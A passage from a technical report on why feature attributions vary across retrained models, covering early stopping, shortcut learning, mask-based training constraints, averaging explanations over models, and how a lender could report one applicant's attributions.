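| Waterbirds | 1 epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1 epoch | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | 50 epochs | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 3 epochs | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | 20 epochs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On Waterbirds, a network stopped after one epoch misclassified almost every bird in the worst group, yet its average accuracy was close to 94%. One epoch is an extreme choice, and a held-out check would have let training continue because average accuracy was still rising. The CelebA result is more worrying in practice, because worst-group accuracy differed by 16 points while average accuracy differed by only 0.2, which is hardly enough to guide a stopping rule. On MultiNLI, the length of training made almost no difference.

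Strong weight decay also favoured the shortcut. It reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, although average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. Weight decay can therefore remove the seed's influence and still leave every network relying on the background.

Training networks to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error reversed the effect of early stopping. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% after one epoch of this training and 76.9% after 300. Early stopping therefore favours shortcuts only when they reduce the training objective fastest, as they often do under ordinary training.

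*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses this tendency to counter shortcut learning. The method trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, records the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. This depends on the first network having learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions.

On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training photographs but 19.1% of the first network's errors. The first network misclassified 87.5% of them. The second network had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The method worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and did worse when it trained for much less or much more.

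Just Train Twice also shows how misleading ordinary held-out accuracy can be. Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and other settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out photographs whose backgrounds they knew. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker weight decay. The labelled set can be small, since 119 held-out photographs were enough to get a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds, but someone must already suspect the shortcut to label it.

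Neither study calculated attributions, but if one shortcut dominates early in training, explanations should agree across networks stopped at that point. A developer who chose the stopping time with the most stable explanations might therefore select the networks that relied most on the background.

### Two kinds of black box

Only people who control a model's training can use early stopping. The term "black box" can obscure this, because it sometimes means a model whose internal workings are too complicated to understand. A bank that trains its own neural network has a black box in this sense, but it can still choose when to stop training, save the weights at every epoch and retrain with other seeds.

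The term can also mean a finished model that a user can query but not inspect or retrain. A bank that buys credit scores from another company can send in applications and run KernelSHAP on the scores it receives. It cannot stop training earlier or find out how another seed would have changed the explanations.

Anyone with a copy of a boosted model can cut it back to its earlier trees. Training a neural network overwrites its earlier weights, so a user who wants an earlier version needs a copy that the developer saved during training.

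### Fewer epochs and more stable explanations

Despite these obstacles, there is direct evidence that shorter training can make a network's explanations more stable. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasons given to a loan applicant would stay the same after the model was updated. They trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three tabular data sets, then retrained them on slightly altered data. In most experiments, they altered the data by adding random noise to the inputs.

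In data on 9,871 credit applicants, explanations changed more when the original network had trained for more epochs. A retrained network was most similar to the original after about 20 epochs, even when the original had trained for 60, and became less similar with further training.

However, both networks started from the same random weights. Meyer and colleagues chose this because earlier work had shown that attributions change with the seed. Two networks with the same starting weights give identical explanations at first and diverge as they fit different data, so training for fewer epochs gives them less time to diverge, whereas networks with different seeds give different explanations even before training. The results therefore agree with the linear analysis, in which stopping early reduces the effect of new data, but the experiment did not test how early stopping affects variation between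 seeds.

The same experiments provide more support for weight decay. The researchers retrained networks on life expectancy data from different countries after adding data from more recent years.

| Weight decay | Average change in gradients | Agreement on top features, gradients | Agreement on top features, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

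Agreement here is the share of a network's top features that were also top features with the same sign after retraining. Test accuracy was between 93% and 94% for all three original networks. The change in gradients fell by 99%, but agreement on top features improved much less. The 99% figure exaggerates the benefit because weight decay also makes the gradients smaller. Halving every gradient, for example, would halve the distance between two sets of gradients without changing the ranking.

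Meyer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the weights can move when the data change. Apart from a small constant, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay halves it. The proof assumes that training on a given data set always ends at the same solution, so it does not account for different seeds leading to different solutions.

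In their experiments with trees, random forests generally gave more stable explanations than single trees. Stronger regularisation made SHAP values for boosted trees more stable, but its effect on LIME, another explanation method, was erratic. They did not vary the number of boosting rounds.

### Stopping when attributions settle

Since held-out error is an unreliable guide to explanations, a developer could monitor the explanations instead. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes choosing the epoch at which attributions stop changing. After each epoch, the method calculates attributions for the same 500 held-out texts and compares them with the previous epoch's. The drift is 1 minus the average rank correlation. The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average drift over that epoch and the next is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

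Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models on two text classification tasks for five epochs, with three seeds each. The stabilisation point came at epoch 3 in every run, but the definition makes this result almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values, for example 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for epochs 2 to 5. Their median is the average of the middle two, 0.25, which is also the average drift over epochs 3 and 4. Any run in which the drift falls steadily would give epoch 3, whether the attributions had nearly settled or were still changing a lot. The rule also needs the median of the whole run, so a developer can use it to select a saved epoch afterwards but not to decide when to stop training.

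The paper suggests that stopping near this point can preserve or improve performance on unusual data while matching ordinary accuracy. It reports no tests on unusual data, and a note still in the draft suggests that the claim could be removed. Ordinary accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower at the chosen epoch than at the best epoch.

In one experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80% of the training texts an artificial word that matched the correct label. The share of attribution given to this word peaked near the stabilisation point. If the attributions were accurate, the rule picked roughly the epoch when the models depended most on the shortcut, which is a reason to avoid that epoch.

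Attributions can also settle within each run while different runs still disagree. In the example with two weights, the drift falls to zero from either starting point, but the two explanations remain reversed.

### Using early stopping to measure importance

Early stopping has a more promising use in measuring how much a feature matters to a prediction task. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, by Sun and Raskutti, defines a feature's importance as the increase in prediction error when a model cannot use it. Training a new model without each feature would measure this, but it takes a lot of computing time. Replacing the feature with its average in the trained model is quicker, but the model then cannot learn to rely on other features instead.

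Suppose the target is 1.5 × (input 1) + 1.2 × (input 2) plus noise, and the inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Replacing input 1 with its average raises the squared error by 1.5², or 2.25. Retraining the model without input 1 would raise the weight of input 2 from 1.2 to 2.4, which partly makes up for the missing input, so the error would rise by only 0.81.

Sun and Raskutti's method starts from the trained model, replaces the feature with its average and continues training until the held-out error stops improving. A network adjusts its existing weights, while a boosted model adds more trees. Training starts close to the right answer, so a short period is often enough. Stopping too soon would still exaggerate the feature's importance. For example, if the weight of input 2 had reached only 1.8, the estimate would be 1.17 instead of 0.81.

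In simulations, the estimates stayed accurate for both networks and boosted trees as the correlation between inputs rose, while simply replacing the feature increasingly overstated its importance. Using the method to calculate a form of Shapley value was two to three times faster than full retraining. The theory covers very wide networks and a special type of boosted tree in one framework, so early stopping can serve the same purpose in both kinds of model.

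This kind of importance depends less on the seed than an ordinary attribution does, because it isn't affected by how one model happens to divide its weights. If two inputs are exact copies, removing either one does no lasting harm, so each has an importance of zero, whichever copy the original model relied on more. That score is misleading when the inputs carry useful information, which is one reason the researchers turned to Shapley values. They compared their estimates with known values and with full retraining, but did not measure how much the estimates varied between seeds on the same data.

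The result also measures how useful a feature is for the task, whereas SHAP measures how one particular model used it, which is what a rejected loan applicant needs to know. Sun and Raskutti describe their method as suitable for black-box models, but it requires access to the trained model and data for training it further, so a customer who can only send queries cannot use it.

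## Whether to constrain the model, average over models or report the disagreement

Early stopping cannot determine how much a model relies on each of several interchangeable inputs. A developer can instead constrain training so that fewer solutions remain, average the explanations of many models, or report how much the explanations differ. The best choice depends on what the explanation is for.

### Adding what the data lack

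In the earlier example with two weights, the training case required the weights to add up to 2 and left the difference between them to chance. A penalty on the first weight supplies the missing condition. If training minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λw₁²

then for any positive λ the only solution is (0, 2), whatever the starting weights. Every retrained model gives all the credit to the second input. If the developer penalises the wrong input, every model ends at (2, 0) instead, and the explanations agree just as well.

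Weight decay is a less targeted constraint. Meyer and colleagues found that it made explanations more stable, but in the Waterbirds experiments, networks trained with strong weight decay still relied on the background. A developer who knows which inputs are irrelevant can use a more targeted constraint.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use masks that mark the parts of a training example that should not matter, such as a coloured patch beside a mole. An older method, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the usual error:

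loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared gradients over the masked inputs)

The penalty pushes the network's gradient with respect to the masked inputs towards zero at each training example, but a small gradient there does not guarantee a small response nearby. A ReLU unit that switches on only when the patch gets slightly brighter has a gradient of zero until then, so the penalty has no effect on it. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the worst case within a set distance of the training example, changing only the masked inputs. Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation for complex networks, so they tried three approximations: random sampling, a directed search, and interval arithmetic, which gives a guaranteed upper limit.

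The method was tested on data with known shortcuts. In one data set of film reviews, every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the test reviews, the two words appeared at random. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Older penalty | Best version of the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a grey patch | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
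| Skin images with an added patch | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with an added word | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| Skin cancer photographs | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Plant images | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

The last column takes whichever approximation did best on each data set, which flatters the new method a little. No single one won everywhere.

The researchers reported how much accuracy varied between runs but did not compare the runs' attributions. On the plant images, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 10 percentage points with ordinary training, 21 with the older penalty, 29 with random sampling and 1 with interval arithmetic. So a constraint can make retrained models more or less alike, depending on how well training enforces it.

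Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to counter the shortcut, and their quality mattered more than their number. Enlarging the masks did the most harm. A mask that covers part of the mole as well as the patch discourages every network from using real signs of cancer.

Weight decay may also explain some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to masks. When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay at its usual strength, the methods that relied on it performed about equally well regardless of how many examples had masks. The version based on interval arithmetic worked without weight decay.

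Removing one shortcut can strengthen another, as Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge, citing Li and colleagues (2023). Suppose a model has three inputs that are always equal, and their weights start at zero and must add up to 2 after training. Without a penalty, each weight ends at 0.67. With a penalty on the first weight, they end at 0, 1 and 1. If the second input is also a shortcut, the penalty has increased the model's reliance on it by half.

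### Concepts built into a language model

Masks restrict which inputs a model uses. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, restrict the form of the explanation. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, meaning topics or styles that a person would recognise, and software that labels passages of training text with them. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to detect these concepts, along with unlabelled ones that it discovers during training. Just before the output layer, the model rebuilds its internal state from the concepts. The output layer is linear, so the score of each candidate word splits exactly:

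score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model also trains on text with some words masked, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. This makes the mask a more natural baseline than zero for attributions to input words. However, the calculation still uses blends of the mask and the real word, which never occur in training.

Madsen and colleagues argue that their design deals with instability because retraining changes the weights but not the list of concepts, whereas with sparse autoencoders even the list of features changes with the seed. But the concept scores can still differ between runs. One run could credit a word mostly to "sports" and another mostly to "competition", just as two networks can divide credit differently between correlated inputs. The researchers' four measures of interpretability each describe a single model, so they cannot show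 whether retrained models would agree.

The evidence on how constraining a model affects its performance is stronger. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, about 4% of them in the concept module. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, trained over a thousandfold range of computation, all four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased.

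In Steerling-8B, concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share with a human-readable label is smaller. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe "concept leakage", in which a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The explanations from retrained models could then all attribute an output to "sports" when it depended on gender.

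### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging does not require knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant. DASH, a method proposed by Caraker and colleagues, trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings. It restricts each tree to between 10% and 50% of the features, so that different models use different members of a correlated group. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 of them that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values. Plain seed retraining is a simpler method that trains 30 models with the same settings but different seeds and averages their SHAP values.

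The table shows the average rank correlation between repetitions of each procedure.

| Data | One tuned model | Seed retraining | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Artificial, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

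Averaging helped most where single models were least stable. It also stabilised the leading features more than the first row suggests. On the same linear data, the overlap of the top five features rose from 0.546 for one tuned model to 0.863 with DASH and 0.922 with seed retraining.

Training many models and keeping only one did not improve stability. On the breast-tumour data, the best of 200 tuned models had a stability of 0.339, no better than the best of 30. Averaging models chosen at random from DASH's well-performing candidates gave 0.919, so DASH's careful selection added little beyond averaging on this dataset.

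Averaging over independently trained models makes explanations more stable because the models' arbitrary differences tend to cancel. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of 5 across seeds, the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 5/√25, or 1. Trees within one boosted model are not independent, so adding more of them may not cancel an early arbitrary choice.

Repeating the explanation of one model does not make it more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test in which correlated features swapped places 19% of the time in single models. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for the same model left the rate at 19%, while averaging 25 models reduced it to 4%.

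Models trained on the same data still share its peculiarities. Caraker and colleagues combined seven artificial data sets with seven model seeds to separate the two sources of variation. Compared with one tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to the choice of model by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. Their results on real data come from a fixed split, so the improvement on breast tumours does not measure how the average would change with new patients.

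Some pairs of features also need a great many models. To put two averages in the right order with 95% probability, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the number of models as

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between the features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For the perimeter and area of tumours, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the order would take about 120 models to settle. For exactly interchangeable features Δ is zero, and no number of models is enough. The honest report is then a tie.

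Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose equal credit within a correlated group as a target. To measure accuracy on artificial data, they define the features in a group as equally important, and DASH spreads credit among such features by design. If a model uses feature A and ignores its near-copy B, an explanation that credits only A is legitimate. The stability scores do not depend on this choice of target.

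These experiments used only tree models. For neural networks, the obvious equivalent is to retrain with new starting weights, since Apicella and colleagues found that differences in starting weights were the main source of disagreement on tabular data. But averaging may help less if the networks learn different interactions between features, which Caraker and colleagues suggest as a reason it worked less well on their nonlinear data.

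### The model that made the decision

SHAP values averaged over several models may not explain a lender's decision to refuse an applicant, because that decision is usually based on one model. Suppose the lender's model predicts a 42% risk of default for an applicant, the retrained models predict 36% on average, and every model's average prediction across all customers is 20%. The averaged SHAP values add up to 16 percentage points, but the lender has to explain the 22-point difference between its own model's prediction and the 20% average.

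Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, discussed in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An average over models that played no part in the decision seems a poor way to meet that duty. *The Attribution Impossibility* itself advises developers debugging a deployed model to report that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about their instability, alongside the average.

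The lender could avoid the mismatch by basing decisions on the average prediction of all the models. SHAP values combine in the same way as predictions, so if every model uses the same background data, the averaged explanation is exactly the explanation of the combined model. However, the lender would have to run and maintain 30 models instead of one.

Averaging explanations over models does not remove the effect of a shortcut that all the models share. If 90% of the attribution falls on the background of a photograph in each of 30 networks, the same will be true of their average, and the result will be very stable.

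### When an average describes no model

If half the models rely only on feature A and half only on feature B, the average gives both features equal credit, though no model uses both. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) looked for this pattern by training logistic regression 1,000 times on each of ten splits of the breast-tumour data, with different strengths of weight penalty, and then clustering the SHAP explanations.

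It found two clusters in every split. In one split, 663 models fell into the first cluster and 337 into the second, with accuracy of about 96% in both. The average explanation lay between the clusters, where there were few models. In another split, representative models from the two clusters predicted a 72% and a 4% probability of cancer for the same patient.

The clusters disappeared when Bensmail fixed the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression has one best solution for each strength, and that solution changes smoothly as the strength changes. This fits the continuous arc the explanations formed. The experiment therefore shows that a developer's choice of settings can change the explanation, but not that the models work in two distinct ways. Both clusters covered the full range of penalties, which is puzzling because nearly equal penalties should give nearly equal explanations.

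The method may even create the clusters. As Bensmail describes it, the method subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the result to length 1. For example, four explanations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line have an average of 2.5. Subtracting the average gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and rescaling gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, so evenly spaced explanations become two clusters.

Bensmail also tested random forests, but not neural networks. Plotting explanations before averaging them is still worthwhile, provided that the plot preserves the original distances between them.

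### Explanation cards

A developer can state how far a given explanation holds instead of summarising many explanations in one. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which accompany an explanation and set out what a reader may conclude from it.

In their first example, a decision tree has turned down a loan applicant. The basic explanation advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving more would also work and housing makes no difference, but the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account. A new job or more dependants might also change the outcome.

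The second example helps a doctor interpret SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. It plots the patient's SHAP value for age beside those of the 50 most similar patients, with a band showing how much the prediction would change at other ages. SHAP values for age can rise from younger to older patients even when making one patient older would lower the predicted risk, so a wide band is a warning not to read the plot as the effect of age.

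Both cards describe how one model behaves across similar people, so they do not cover retraining. The applicant could save 100 marks and still be refused because the bank had updated its model. A lender could add to the cards the share of retrained models that would approve the applicant after the suggested change. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards prevent misunderstandings.

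### Five models and one applicant

Suppose a lender trains a network five times with different seeds. All five versions predict an average default risk of 20%, and for one applicant they predict between 41% and 43%. The table gives the applicant's SHAP values in percentage points.

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
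| Missed payments | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Balance owed | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 3.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Time in current job | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 of 5 |

If Model 1 made the decision, the lender should report Model 1's scores of 11 for missed payments, 8 for the balance and 3 for time in the job. It can add that the first two features raised the predicted risk in all five models and together contributed between 18 and 20 points. It should also disclose that their order was reversed in two of the five.

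It would be wrong to tell this applicant that the balance was the main reason, even though it has the highest mean. No model's scores are close to the means of 8 and 11. Three models have scores near 11 and 9, and the other two have scores near 4 and 15. The mean and standard deviation alone would hide this split, so with only five models the lender should keep every set of scores.

The lender also cannot claim that missed payments would rank first in 60% of retrained models, because a 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 5 models is about 15% to 95%. With 30 out of 50 models, it would be about 45% to 74%.

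The averages are also uncertain. Their difference is 3 points, with a standard error of 3.1. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting a tie when the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors, as it is here. If these five models give a fair estimate of the variation, then by the formula above, about 15 would be enough to tell which feature has the higher average. Missed payments could still rank first in most of the 15. Training more models makes the averages more certain without making the next model's explanation easier to predict.

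### Matching the response to the purpose

To explain one decision, a lender should give the attributions of the model that made it and report how they vary across retrained models. The lender should keep a copy of the exact model, because retraining may change the attributions. If the top two features often swap ranks across retrained models, the lender should name both.

An average over models is more useful than a single model's explanation to a researcher who wants to learn which measurements help to diagnose tumours, because the measurements a single model relies on are partly arbitrary. The researcher should retrain on resampled data as well as with new seeds, and report strongly correlated measurements as a group. Even then, the average shows what this kind of model tends to use for prediction, which may differ from what causes the disease.

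An auditor looking for shortcuts cannot rely on agreement between models. The auditor has to change only the suspect feature in each case and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the developer can use masks to train a new model that ignores the feature. The auditor should then test the new model for both the original shortcut and others, since it may depend more on the others than the old model did.
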